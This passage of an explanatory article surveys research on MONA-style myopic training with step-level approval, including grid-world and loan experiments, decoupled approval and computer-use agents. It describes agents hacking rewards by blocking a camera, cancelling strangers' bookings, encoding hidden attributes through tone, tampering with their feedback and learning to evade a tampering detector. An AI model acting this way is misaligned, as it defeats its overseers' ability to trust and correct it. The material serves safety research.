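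His argument assumes an agent that learns mainly by reinforcement, somewhat as a brain does, and he warns that it may not apply to language models. Part of it clearly does, because if an agent reasons before it clicks, the score for the click will also shape that reasoning. Limiting the number of clicks per step therefore doesn't limit the amount of reasoning in the step.

### Counting a few later rewards

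A developer can also keep the steps small and let a fixed number of later rewards count. Farquhar and colleagues call this *M-step myopia*. At step i, training favours the action with the highest expected value of

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ rᴵ(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + … + γᴹ rᴵ(sᵢ₊ₘ, aᵢ₊ₘ) + rᴬ(sᵢ₊ₘ₊₁, aᵢ₊ₘ₊₁)

where the small m in the subscripts is the same number as M. The immediate rewards for the present action and the next M actions count, and the overseer's approval then stands in for the rest of the task. If M reaches the end of the task, nothing remains for the approval to stand in for, and this is ordinary RL.

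M-step myopia can give rewards within the cut-off their full weight while giving later ones no direct weight. Under any discount factor above 0, by contrast, a large enough reward at step fifty could still affect what the agent learns at step one.

The experiments differ from the formula in two ways. They number the optimisation horizon so that 1 means MONA, with only the present step counting. They also add approval to the reward at every step within the horizon, whereas the formula adds it once at the end. The scores from the restaurant booking show what the experimental version does, with no discounting:

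| Optimisation horizon | Credit for opening with "Menu" | Credit for opening with "Book" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

The direct route ends after three steps, so its total stops at 2.8. The detour takes five steps and scores higher only when all five count. A developer who chose a horizon of 4 would get the right behaviour, the direct route, by only 0.1 points, and might not know the margin was that small.

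Rewards past the cut-off can still have an indirect effect. With a horizon of 2, the credit for the first click includes the reward for the second. But the reward for the third click partly determines what the agent tends to do at the second, so it also affects the first. Farquhar and colleagues describe the result as hard to predict, though probably more benign than optimising for the distant reward directly. At a horizon of 1 this problem disappears.

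A longer horizon also doesn't always mean a higher score. The researchers construct a three-step decision problem in which an agent with a horizon of 1 earns the best possible total, 91, and an agent with a horizon of 2 earns −91. The first agent does better by luck, because the move that looks best immediately happens to lead to the best total, while the move that looks best two steps ahead doesn't. They conclude that a longer horizon usually gives a more capable agent with more room for multi-step hacking, but that nobody can prove this without strong assumptions about the tasks.

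### Camera Dropbox

The researchers varied the horizon in the Camera Dropbox grid world, which they based on a 2015 thought experiment by Stuart Armstrong. In most runs the grid is four cells by four, with an agent, two boxes, and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the right-hand end of the bottom row faces the hole. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going into the hole.

The designer wants the agent to push one box into the hole, but the training reward is 1 for every box pushed in, minus 0.01 for each step. The agent can block the camera's view with one box, push the other into the hole unseen, and then push in the first. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the step penalties total at most 0.5. Even the slowest version of this hack earns about 1.5, while the intended behaviour can't earn more than 1.

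To simulate an overseer, the researchers wrote a second reward, hidden from the agent, that gives 1 for the first box put in the hole and −1 for each later one. They found the best policy under that reward, then calculated the expected remaining reward from each position if the agent followed that policy. These values served as the approval of a well-informed overseer who wants only one box in the hole and knows how to get it there.

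The main experiment used *value iteration* instead of a neural network, because the grid is small enough to keep a table of every position. Value iteration improves the table's entries by working backwards from future rewards. Each round of updates lets the agent look one step further ahead, so the researchers set the horizon by choosing the number of rounds. They tried every horizon from 1 to the full length of the episode. For each horizon, they recorded how often, across different starting positions, the agent failed to solve the task, did what the designer wanted, or hacked the reward.

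With perfect approval, the agent with a horizon of 1 pushed in one box and stopped. As the horizon grew, the agent blocked the camera from more starting positions.

The researchers then made the overseer less reliable by adding random noise to its approval. In one setting the noise had a standard deviation of 0.9, almost as large as the reward for a box. With very noisy approval, the agent often failed at short horizons, presumably because it was following the noise. At intermediate horizons it could take the real reward for a box into account, and it did the task as intended despite the noise. At longer horizons it hacked.

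They also removed the approval completely. The agent then needed a longer horizon to do anything useful, but a myopic agent with no approval was better at avoiding the hack than one with very noisy approval. Noisy approval can reward the moves that block the camera, so a bad enough overseer may be worse for safety than none.

The middle region is encouraging, but it was easier to find here than it would be on a real computer, because the researchers knew what the hack was and could count how often it happened at each horizon. A developer who can't recognise the hack would see only that the training reward keeps rising. The noise was also as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so Camera Dropbox doesn't test the biased errors that human and model overseers make, such as preferring whatever comes with a confident explanation.

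Several further runs support the main result. With a small neural network trained by PPO, MONA learned the intended behaviour, while ordinary RL learned the hack in two of three trials. In the third trial, ordinary RL never settled on the hack and earned much less reward. Starting from an agent that always hacked, MONA took about as many training steps to reach the intended behaviour as it did from scratch. Larger grids made both the task and the hack take longer but did not change the overall pattern.

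The most useful variation for choosing a step size has four partly see-through boxes. Depending on the version, the agent needs one, two or three of them to block the camera. When the hack took more boxes, and therefore more preparation, the researchers could use a longer horizon without causing the hack. They conclude that steps can also safely be larger when a hack takes more work. Since a developer won't know how much work the easiest hack takes, the researchers recommend a conservative estimate.

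On a computer, that estimate also depends on the agent's tools. Cancelling a stranger's reservation might take twenty clicks through a website but only one line in a terminal. A step size that was safe for an agent with a mouse could therefore become unsafe when the developer gives it a terminal, even if the number of actions per step stays the same.

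## Where the approval comes from and what the overseer may see

Whatever the size of a step, MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacking only if the step's score doesn't depend on the step's later consequences. Farquhar and colleagues otherwise allow almost any way of producing the score, including a hand-written rule, a trained model, human preferences, or a research project lasting weeks. Scoring can take that long because it happens during training, when no user is waiting. The agent may also explain its step before the overseer scores it, even though this gives the agent an incentive to be persuasive.

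In practice, a forecast of what a step will achieve can be hard to distinguish from a measurement of what it did achieve. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, ordered roughly from most to least safe.

### Six ways to score one step

In the booking at the full restaurant, the agent could open other people's reservations by changing the web address. The step to be scored is opening a stranger's reservation for a table for four at the right time.

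The most cautious overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves a step only if it would help them do so. An honest clerk would try another time or phone the restaurant. The stranger's page helps with neither, so the step scores low. But this overseer also rejects good steps that they wouldn't know how to follow up, which might include starting a script that watches for cancellations.

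An overseer can instead predict how useful a step will be if the agent continues the task, without seeing what the agent does next. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and their main experiments use it. People can often evaluate a plan they couldn't have made, so the script can now score well. The stranger's page still scores low unless the overseer can think of an honest use for it. This approach gives up some safety, because the overseer now approves plans they couldn't complete themselves and may misjudge where those plans lead.

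Filan raised a version of this worry with Lindner, drawing on a 2020 post by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. In Ngo's example, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer imagines the finished book selling well and approves, without realising that the imagined book is propaganda. The approval rewards the AI for a bad long-term plan, even though the rest of the book doesn't exist yet.

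The overseer could also ask a better forecaster, for example by opening a prediction market on whether the user will get the table. Traders who work out that the agent can cancel the stranger's reservation will bet on success. If the overseer uses the market price as the approval, opening the page gets a high score, although nobody has judged it acceptable. The score is still a forecast, but the overseer no longer understands the reasons for it. Farquhar and colleagues give the same warning about their loan task, where traders might notice the hidden nationality and predict a high reward.

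The next construction measures the score by having the overseer take over from the stranger's page, finish the booking on the real site or in an accurate simulation, and use the resulting reward as the approval. A careful overseer would close the page, but a hurried one might mistake the reservation for the user's own, correct the name on it and press "Save". The checker would then find the right booking and give 1, so opening the page would earn full approval. This method still protects against hacks that the overseer would almost never carry out, but not against those they might complete by accident, and it gives the agent a reason to nudge them into one.

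If the agent itself finishes the task in the simulation, it can cancel the reservation on purpose. Its incentives are then close to those of ordinary RL, and the remaining protection comes from what the simulation leaves out. For example, if the copy of the website contains no strangers' reservations, the agent can't be rewarded for cancelling one, so training doesn't teach it to.

In the most extreme case, the overseer lets the agent finish on the real site, observes the final reward, and does the same calculation as ordinary RL. This removes all of MONA's protection, even if the result is called "approval".

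### Seeing the next screen

In the comments under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah recommended that an overseer of a computer-use agent see the screen immediately after each action. This appears to break the paper's own rule that approval shouldn't depend on direct observations of an action's consequences. Shah's brief explanation was that it seemed safe and would help avoid "a bunch of dumb errors", such as an inattentive overseer approving a click on "Menu".

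An overseer who sees the menu load after the agent clicks "Menu" can give that click a low score. Without the next screen, the overseer would discover the mistake only when judging the following step, after already approving the click. The next screen would also show a button that didn't respond, a calendar that jumped to Saturday, or a pop-up that intercepted the click. It wouldn't show an error that appears several pages later, such as booking at the wrong branch of a chain.

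The incentive theorem helps explain why this could be safe. Under the theorem, a MONA agent already has an incentive to control the state immediately after its action. Showing that state to the overseer gives the agent a reason to make the next screen look good, but no reason to arrange the screens after it. The agent could still exploit this in a single step, for instance by opening a page that says "Table reserved" when no table has been reserved.

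The argument gets weaker as steps get longer. One of Shah's steps, at about a hundred actions, could cover the whole booking. The next screen would then be the confirmation page, and an overseer who looked mainly at that screen would be rewarding the outcome. A developer who uses long steps would have to make sure the overseer also judges the actions that led to the final screen.

### Approval from a frozen model

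Farquhar and colleagues tested basing approval on the result when someone other than the agent finishes the task. They used Loan Applications again, but a frozen model (one that training doesn't change) read the agent's summary and made the decision. The reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The update was still myopic, so the reward for the agent's own later decision didn't count toward the summary.

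The hacking returned. The agent learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model responded to the tone. Swapping the nationality labels, as in the main experiment, showed that nationality was influencing the decisions. MONA had avoided this when the approval came from a model that rated the summary.

To see why, suppose that a Welsh applicant has weak finances, and that the frozen model accepts her after 60% of neutral summaries and 90% of warm ones. The recorded decision is to accept, so a summary scores 1 if the model accepts her and −1 if it rejects her. A neutral summary then scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and a warm one scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Myopic training on those scores teaches the agent to write warmly about Welsh applicants and, by the same arithmetic, coldly about English ones.

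In the theorem's terms, there is again a path from the summary, through a later decision, to the reward for the summary. The agent can't coordinate with its future self, but it can learn to steer the frozen model, which already reacts predictably to tone. A short optimisation horizon therefore gives little protection if the score for the current step already includes the final result.

### Decoupled approval

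Farquhar and colleagues describe this use of a frozen model as conceptually related to an older method, *decoupled approval*, which addresses a different problem. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) is about training agents that are able to tamper with their own feedback, as a computer-use agent might if it could reach the file containing its scores.

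At each step, the method draws two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent carries out one, and the overseer scores the other. Training then makes the scored action more or less likely and does not use the one the agent carried out.

Suppose the agent can either do honest work, which the overseer rates 0.9, or tamper with the file, which the overseer rates 0.2. Tampering adds 5 to the next score recorded in the file. If the overseer scores the action that the agent carries out, tampering gets 5.2 and honest work gets 0.9, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupling, the overseer may score a different action from the one the agent carries out. If the agent tampers, the recorded score is 5.9 when the overseer scores honest work and 5.2 when it scores tampering. If the agent doesn't tamper, the scores are 0.9 and 0.2. Honest work scores 0.7 higher in both cases.

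Uesato and colleagues prove that if tampering shifts every score by the same amount, the policy-gradient update is unchanged on average. They don't expect this condition to hold in many real settings. For example, an action might alter the file so that only actions that alter the file get higher scores.

They also tested the method in a three-dimensional world where the agent collects apples. The world stores each score as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry. The approval came from a neural network trained on a version of the task where the agent couldn't affect its feedback. The network learned the value of each action from the true rewards and was not designed to penalise tampering.

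| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Myopic approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| RL on true rewards that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval rows are for the policy-gradient version, and the results are averages over two random seeds. Most of the improvement came from myopic approval alone. The myopic agents tampered when they came across the blocks on the way to the apples, but didn't seek them out. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from it.

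Decoupling wouldn't have prevented the hack in the loan task. If the overseer sampled a second summary and gave it to the frozen model, that summary's tone would still influence the model's decision and therefore the summary's score. Decoupled approval protects a good judgement from interference before it reaches the training process, but it can't make a measurement of outcomes a good judgement.

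It also conflicts with Shah's advice, because there is no next screen to look at if the agent doesn't carry out the action that the overseer scores. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this makes approval harder to give, since the overseer has to imagine what the action would have done. They describe another option, in which a person scores each proposed action before the agent carries it out, but consider it impractical. The choice probably depends on what the agent can access. An agent confined to a restaurant's website can't edit its scores, so it makes sense to show the overseer the next screen. If the agent has a terminal on the machine that stores the scores, scoring its actions before they run would be safer.

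### Learned approval in Camera Dropbox

Farquhar and colleagues left it to others to find out which kind of approval best balances safety and ability. Heath, an independent researcher, began studying this in March 2026 using Camera Dropbox, the grid world in which an agent can block a camera and collect its reward twice. Heath confirmed the original contrast between MONA and ordinary RL using data released by the MONA researchers. This checks their published result but doesn't independently repeat the full neural-network training.

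The new part is a set of replacements for the perfect overseer. One adds noise to its approval, another gives systematically wrong approval, and the rest learn from examples. In the learned versions, one simple classifier estimates the probability that a move belongs to an attempt with the intended behaviour, and a second estimates the probability that it belongs to a hack. The approval is the first estimate minus the second, so a move with estimates of 0.7 and 0.1 would get 0.6. Some versions also calibrate the classifiers by adjusting their estimates to match how often each result occurs.

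| Agent | Training steps | Hacked the reward | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL (released data) | about 1,000,000 | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval (released data) | about 1,000,000 | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval (new run) | 1,536 | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The best learned overseer was a calibrated one with an optimisation horizon of 1. Its agent never hacked, but it failed to do the task as intended in about 88% of attempts. None of the other learned overseers led to strong hacking, and the usual problem was again failure to do the task.

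This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. As Heath points out, an agent that can hardly push a box into the hole has little chance to block the camera first. The new runs had between 768 and 3,072 training steps, and most used a single random seed. With longer training, the agents might have learned the task or the hack. Heath also says the classifiers may have been too poor to teach the agent anything.

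Another difficulty is that someone has to label the attempts the classifiers learn from as intended or hacked. This is easy on a grid of sixteen cells with one known hack, but MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognise the hack. If the labels came from the reward used in training, an attempt that blocked the camera and scored twice would count as the best example. Heath hasn't yet tested approval based on finishing the task in a simulation, so the experiments don't show whether safety falls steadily as approval depends more on outcomes.

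### Who could approve

On a real computer, the simplest overseer is a person, who can refuse a step that seems wrong even if no rule covers it. A model prompted with written instructions can judge far more steps. Farquhar and colleagues suggest a variant of *constitutional AI*, in which a model judges outputs against written principles. In their variant, the model would look for steps that show sound reasoning or good practical sense. A *process reward model*, which scores individual steps, could be trained on people's judgements and then used on steps that nobody has time to read.

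These sources can also be combined. In Kokotajlo's sketch, two models argued about each action while a third judged. Another commenter under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues described a similar scheme in more detail, for models that reason at length in writing. A person sees a problem, its intended solution, part of the agent's reasoning and two possible next steps. Two models each argue for a different step until the person is convinced which is better. A model might argue that a step sounds insightful but only rephrases a sentence from 50,000 tokens earlier, or that an irrelevant step may contain a hidden message.

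A judge model then learns to imitate the person, and the debaters learn to persuade the judge. The approval comes from a model trained on the judge's scores. People stay involved so that the judge keeps learning from new cases as the agent improves.

The commenter wanted the person to value understandable steps as well as progress. A correct leap that the person can't follow should score lower than several small steps to the same conclusion. This fits MONA's purpose, though it would make the agent somewhat less capable. Showing the person the intended solution is also compatible with MONA, because the solution doesn't depend on what the agent did.

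The scheme depends on the debate bringing out the truth. The debaters could be copies of the agent, although the commenter noted that copies might collude. The commenter thought the feedback would stay reliable for agents below superhuman ability and reasoning of less than a million tokens, but gave no experimental evidence. The comparison with outcome rewards is more convincing. If an agent can mislead a person and two debaters about one step, it can probably mislead them more easily about the result of several weeks' work.

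In the booking, one sentence from a debater would be enough to remind a tired person that the agent has no good reason to open a reservation.

### How outcomes can leak back in

In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues rule out step rewards that are "reverse-engineered from outcomes". A developer can easily create such rewards by accident, because labelling steps by outcome takes the least work. Suppose a developer collects successful bookings and trains a process reward model to rate every step in them as good. If the agent cancelled a stranger's reservation during one of them, the model learns to reward the cancellation. It also learns to reward clicking "Menu" by mistake if the agent later recovered.

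A more precise method is to let a model finish the task many times from each step and record how often it succeeds. This has the same flaw as the frozen model in the loan task, even though it looks like careful supervision of individual steps. People can introduce the flaw too if they label steps after seeing how the attempt ended. A developer can avoid that by hiding the rest of the recording from the labelers until they have given their scores.

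Outcomes can also leak into the approval scores when a developer retrains the overseer. Suppose a judge model has been giving 0.1 to the step of opening a stranger's reservation, and the developer wants its scores to predict success better. In 20 of 1,000 recorded attempts, the agent opened such a page, and 18 of those 20 ended with the right table. Of the other 980 attempts, 600 succeeded. A judge trained to predict success from these records would give about 0.9 to attempts in which the agent opened a stranger's reservation and about 0.6 to the rest. An agent then trained on this judge's per-step approval would learn to open strangers' reservations.

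The proof that MONA can improve on an expert also shows what happens if the developer repeats the training. After training an agent on forecasts of the expert's rewards, the developer could measure the rewards that the improved agent collects, retrain the overseer to predict them, and train the agent again. Repeating this cycle is called *policy iteration*, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Under ideal conditions, it ends with the policy that earns the highest total reward, including any reward from hacks. Repeated rounds can therefore discover a long scheme even though each round of training is myopic.

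An overseer can still learn from failures. A person could review a failed booking, notice that a button on the site only joins a waiting list, and add that fact to the judge's instructions. Information from the outcome then reaches the judge, but only after a person has understood why the step failed. A judge retrained directly on success rates can learn that a step works without anyone knowing why.

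Developers also use outcomes when they choose between training runs. Suppose a developer trains ten agents with different instructions for the judge and keeps the one that completes the most bookings. If one agent has learned the cancellation trick by accident, the developer may well keep that one. The same can happen when a developer chooses the optimisation horizon. In Camera Dropbox, the hack earns more of the measured reward than the intended behaviour, so choosing the horizon with the highest measured reward would favour hacking.

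This leak is much weaker than ordinary RL because it only affects which existing agent is chosen, whereas ordinary RL adjusts individual actions over thousands of attempts. It is also hard to avoid completely, because a developer has to check whether the agent works. Farquhar and colleagues chose one of their plotted Camera Dropbox runs as the best of three by measured reward, although they report that all three behaved similarly.

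A developer can reduce the risk by choosing between finished agents with a more careful check than would be practical in training. For ten agents, someone could phone the restaurants and ask whether any other customer had lost a table. This check should stay out of the reward. Uesato and colleagues built a tampering detector that caught all tampering by an ordinary RL agent held out for testing. When they penalised a new agent for setting it off, the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. They suggest using a detector to decide whether to release an agent. Even then, a developer who keeps training new agents until one passes is slowly selecting for agents that can get past the detector.

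## Computer-use agents already trained on step-level judgements

Since 2025, several research groups have trained computer-use agents on judgements of single steps. They mostly wanted to make learning more efficient, because a single reward after dozens of clicks doesn't show which clicks helped. None of the groups built their system to test MONA, and most of the systems resemble it only partly.

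We can tell how close each system comes to training on step approval alone by asking whether the judge scores a step without knowing how the task turned out, whether the score counts for that step alone, and whether the judge uses no labels derived from outcomes. A system that fails any of these tests can give the agent credit for setting up a scheme that nobody approved.

*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent for websites on a model's approval of single actions, and *STEVE* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) does the same for Windows. *WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025), which shares its first author with PRO-CUA, uses step scores to choose which actions an agent should imitate.

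The other four use step scores in ordinary RL. *GUI-Shepherd* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gets the scores from a judge trained on human labels. (GUI stands for graphical user interface, the windows and buttons the agent operates.) *ProgRM* (2025) rewards estimated progress, and *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) rewards reaching milestones. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines an outcome reward with step scores given after the attempt ends.

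| System | Scored without knowing the task's result? | Credit confined to the step? | Judge free of outcome-derived labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, PRO-CUA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lu and colleagues, STEVE | Yes, but the judge sees the next screen | Yes | Yes |
| He and colleagues, WebSTAR | No, only steps from successful attempts count | Yes | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, GUI-Shepherd | Yes | No | Yes |
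| *ProgRM* | Yes | No | No |
| Zheng and colleagues, milestones | No | No | No |
| Shang and colleagues, adaptive groups | No | No | Yes |

A "yes" in the last column means the researchers didn't train the judge on the results of computer tasks. Several judges are general models such as GPT-4o, and their developers may have used outcome rewards to train them for other purposes.

### Approving clicks that the agent never makes

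PRO-CUA alternates between two stages. In the first, the current agent attempts tasks on live websites while the system records each screen it reaches and the actions that led there. The second stage uses these records instead of the live websites. At each recorded point, the agent proposes several new actions, with a written thought for each, and a judge model marks every proposal 1 or 0 without any being carried out. GRPO compares each mark with the average for the same point and makes the better proposals more likely. The updated agent then returns to the live websites to repeat the first stage.

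Suppose the agent is on the restaurant's home page and proposes eight actions. Two are clicks on "Book", which the judge marks 1, and six are clicks elsewhere, which it marks 0. The average is 0.25, so each click on "Book" is 0.75 above average and each of the others is 0.25 below. If all eight had been clicks on "Book", every mark would equal the average and the agent would learn nothing from this screen. The calculation doesn't include what would have happened after the click, so this is per-step approval, with one action per step.

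It also resembles decoupled approval, although He and colleagues wanted to avoid running slow websites in the middle of training, not to prevent tampering.

The judge receives the task, the past actions, and a screenshot with red marks showing where the proposed click would land. Its instructions are to predict what the action would do and to reject the action if a strictly better one exists. It must also reject clicks that miss their target, actions that assume something not on the screen, and actions that waste a step. The foresight therefore comes from the judge, as MONA requires.

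However, these instructions cover only whether an action is accurate and useful, not whether it is acceptable. A judge following them would probably reject opening a stranger's reservation, because the page seems irrelevant to making a new booking. But if the judge worked out how the page could help the user get a table, it would have no instruction to reject the action.

He and colleagues also filter the recorded screens, keeping only those from attempts in which the agent reported an answer, right or wrong, within the limit of 20 actions. This removes long stretches in which the agent was stuck on one page. The filter uses information about how an attempt turned out, so on a very strict reading of the first test it would count against PRO-CUA. But it only affects which screens the agent practises on. It doesn't change which proposal scores best on a given screen, so it gives the agent no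 reason to prepare a scheme.

The researchers ran ten rounds of 256 tasks, starting from the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model. They compared PRO-CUA with two other ways of learning from the agent's own attempts. *Filtered behaviour cloning* trains the agent to imitate every step of its successful attempts. *Rule-based step RL* uses the same GRPO update as PRO-CUA, but takes screens only from successful attempts and rewards a proposal for matching what the agent did on that screen.

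The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on three benchmarks that use live websites.

| Model and training | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 27.5 | 18.1 | 16.7 |
| 4B, filtered behaviour cloning | 29.7 | 26.4 | 23.7 |
| 4B, rule-based step RL | 34.7 | 27.8 | 29.9 |
| 4B, PRO-CUA | 42.4 | 34.7 | 28.8 |
| 8B, before training | 25.6 | 20.8 | 12.2 |
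| 8B, filtered behaviour cloning | 31.8 | 23.6 | 26.9 |
| 8B, rule-based step RL | 33.8 | 25.0 | 26.2 |
| 8B, PRO-CUA | 43.2 | 30.6 | 28.2 |

PRO-CUA did best in every comparison except the 4B model on Online-Mind2Web, where rule-based rewards did slightly better. The gains were largest on WebVoyager, whose websites are closest to those in the training tasks. Some of the other differences amount to only a few tasks. The Mind2Web-Live percentages are consistent with a test of 72 tasks, which would make PRO-CUA's 6.9-point lead over rule-based rewards with the 4B model a difference of five tasks.

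Comparing a judge's forecasts with rule-based rewards is useful here because both methods score each step separately. But the rule-based scores are derived from outcomes, so they also reward mistakes made in attempts that later succeeded. On most of the tests, the agent learned more from the judge's forecasts than from the rule-based scores.

Much of PRO-CUA's advantage seems to come from having more screens to learn from. In a separate WebVoyager experiment, He and colleagues limited the judge to screens from successful attempts, which the rules also used. The 4B agent then reached almost 37%, about 2 points above its result with the rules. With screens from failed attempts included, the lead was 7.7 points. Being able to use those extra screens is still an advantage of approval, because a rule that copies successful attempts can't learn from failed ones.

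The same experiment compared two judges, Qwen3-VL-4B, which is from the same model family as the agent and the same size, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Qwen gave an average mark above 0.7, while GPT-5-mini's average was about 0.5. Yet the agents they trained scored almost the same, at 36.6% and 36.8%. He and colleagues attribute this to GRPO, which only compares proposals for the same screen, so a judge's overall strictness largely cancels out. Random mistakes should also average out over many screens, but consistent ones would not, and two judges that consistently make the same mistakes could train equally good agents.

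A language model, GPT-5, also did the final marking, using the record of each attempt and its screenshots to judge whether the agent had succeeded. Training an agent to satisfy one model might inflate the score it gets from another. This is less of a worry because the agent did about as well when it was trained with the Qwen judge, without any judgements from an OpenAI model.

PRO-CUA doesn't compare its agent with one trained by RL on outcomes over full trajectories. The paper argues that such training is expensive on live websites and that its rewards are too sparse, but it doesn't test this alternative. The results show that per-step approval can make a web agent substantially better, but not how much better the agent would have become if training had also counted later rewards.

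### What the judge knows about later steps

In STEVE, the judge is shown slightly more of an action's consequences than in PRO-CUA. GPT-4o receives the agent's reasoning, its action, and the screens immediately before and after, then labels the action good or bad. Lu and colleagues say comparing the two screens makes invalid or mistaken clicks easy to identify. Rohin Shah recommended this arrangement for MONA. The judge still isn't shown how the task ended, unless the screen after the action is the last one.

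An action counts as good only if the reasoning behind it is correct and it leads to the screen the agent expected. This test rejects a click on a button that does nothing, but it requires less foresight than the instructions for the PRO-CUA judge, which must compare the action with other possible ones. An agent that reasons plausibly but opens the booking page for the wrong branch of a restaurant could still pass, because the next screen will look as the agent expected.

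STEVE credits each action according to its own label, using *Kahneman-Tversky Optimization* (KTO), a method that makes actions labelled good more likely and those labelled bad less likely. KTO can use each labelled action separately, so it doesn't need several proposed actions for the same screen, which are difficult to collect when the agent has to carry out every action that the judge scores.

Lu and colleagues generated over 4,000 Windows tasks and collected 4,820 attempts. On tasks in the Windows file manager, their 7-billion-parameter agent consistently did better when trained with KTO than with supervised fine-tuning, which imitates good examples and ignores bad ones. They also report a 22% success rate on WindowsAgentArena, a broader benchmark, but that is not a result of step-level training, because GPT-4o planned the actions and the researchers' own model located the buttons.

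Shang and colleagues let the judge see much more. After an attempt ends, their system divides it into subgoals, using the agent's own descriptions of what it was doing. The judge scores each action, taking into account what the agent did later within the same subgoal. It then rates how much each subgoal contributed to the task, and revises these ratings after reviewing all the subgoals together. An action's reward is its own score multiplied by its subgoal's rating, so an action scored 0.8 in a subgoal rated 0.6 gets 0.48.

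They argue that the purpose of an action often becomes clear only afterwards. This is a drawback of judging in advance, and their judge matched human labels more often when given a whole subgoal than when given a fixed window of five screenshots. But judging in hindsight also restores the incentive that MONA removes, because a step's score then depends on what the agent does after it.

Shang and colleagues use these step scores only to supplement the outcome reward, which they still apply to every step of an attempt, so a step with a poor score can gain credit overall if the attempt succeeds.

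### Learning from attempts that succeeded

WebSTAR shows that successful attempts at a task can contain many bad steps. OpenAI's computer-use model attempted 1,326 web tasks 16 times each, and GPT-4o selected 13,338 attempts that it judged successful. o4-mini then scored each step in those attempts from 0 to 10, suggesting three alternatives and lowering the score if it judged one of them more effective. About 46,000 of the 97,000 steps scored above 5 and were kept.

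A model trained to imitate only the steps that passed completed 39.6% of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 29.9% for a model trained to imitate all the steps, and it used about half as much training data. The rejected steps remained in the history given to the model, so it could learn how to recover from a mistake without learning to make it.

WebSTAR suggests that mistakes like the booking agent's click on "Menu" are common in real attempts. o4-mini rated more than half of the steps in the successful attempts as wrong or inferior. RL on outcomes can gradually sort good steps from bad ones by comparing many attempts, but training an agent to imitate successful attempts teaches it the bad steps along with the good ones.

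WebSTAR fails the first test because GPT-4o discards failed attempts before o4-mini scores any steps, so a sensible step from a failed attempt never counts. If an attempt succeeds through a trick, its steps still reach o4-mini, which then has to give them low scores. The step scores therefore refine the selection by outcome rather than replace it.

ProgRM trains a judge model to estimate how much of a task the agent has completed, from 0 to 1. In one version, the judge's training labels depend on outcomes. An algorithm finds the sequence of actions that successful attempts at the same task have in common, then labels each screen by how far through that sequence the agent has got. If the successful bookings all involved cancelling a stranger's reservation, the cancellation would be part of the sequence. A second version takes its labels from milestones that the benchmark's designers had already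 defined.

Zheng and colleagues use a language model to extract a list of milestones from successful attempts during training. The language model updates the list when the agent finds a better way to succeed. The updates are meant to reward useful shortcuts, such as searching for an item instead of scrolling to it, but they could also turn a harmful shortcut into a milestone. Because the list keeps changing, the developer can't review it once and then rely on it.

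Their system also gives steps credit for what happens later. In a failed attempt, every step earns the fraction of milestones that the agent reached. If the agent reached two out of four, its first click earns 0.5 even if both milestones came much later. In a successful attempt, only the steps that reach milestones earn a milestone reward, but every step receives the outcome reward. The system therefore fails all three tests, although it scores individual steps.

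### Adding up the scores

GUI-Shepherd has the most independent judge of the four systems that use ordinary RL. Human annotators labelled 52,000 actions on Android devices as helping or hindering the task, and Chen and colleagues trained the judge on these labels. GPT-4o only wrote explanations for the labels. The researchers removed examples that the annotators marked "unsure".

But the agent's training uses PPO, which also credits an action with the scores of later steps, as the summed scores did in the booking example. So careful human labels don't remove the agent's incentive to set up later steps that will score well.

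Chen and colleagues also tried their judge on single decisions from recorded phone use, with no environment in which the agent could take further steps. The agent proposed several actions for each screen, and GRPO compared their scores, much as in PRO-CUA. The agent chose the right type of action, such as clicking or typing, in 79.6% of decisions, up from 77.4%.

On a separate validation set, training with an ideal reward based on the recorded correct answers raised the share of actions matching the recorded ones from 77.5% to 79.6%, while training with the judge raised it to 79.3%. The judge therefore achieved most of the ideal reward's improvement, though training took 375 updates instead of 200. Matching a recorded action is much easier than completing a task, so these results are better evidence of the quality of the judge's signal than of the resulting agent's abilities.

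The same judge can also choose actions without further training of the agent. At each step, the agent proposed three actions and carried out the one the judge scored highest, which is close to the approval-directed agent that Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. With this method, the agent completed 37.9% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, compared with 32.8% when it chose for itself and 37.0% after RL on outcomes. Choosing by approval was therefore about as effective as outcome training, but the developer has to run the judge at every step whenever someone uses the agent.

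In ProgRM, adding up the scores has a different effect. The reward for each action is the increase in estimated progress. Suppose the estimate starts at 0 and goes to 0.3, stays there for one step, then rises to 0.7 and finally 1.0. The four rewards are

0.3, 0, 0.4, 0.3

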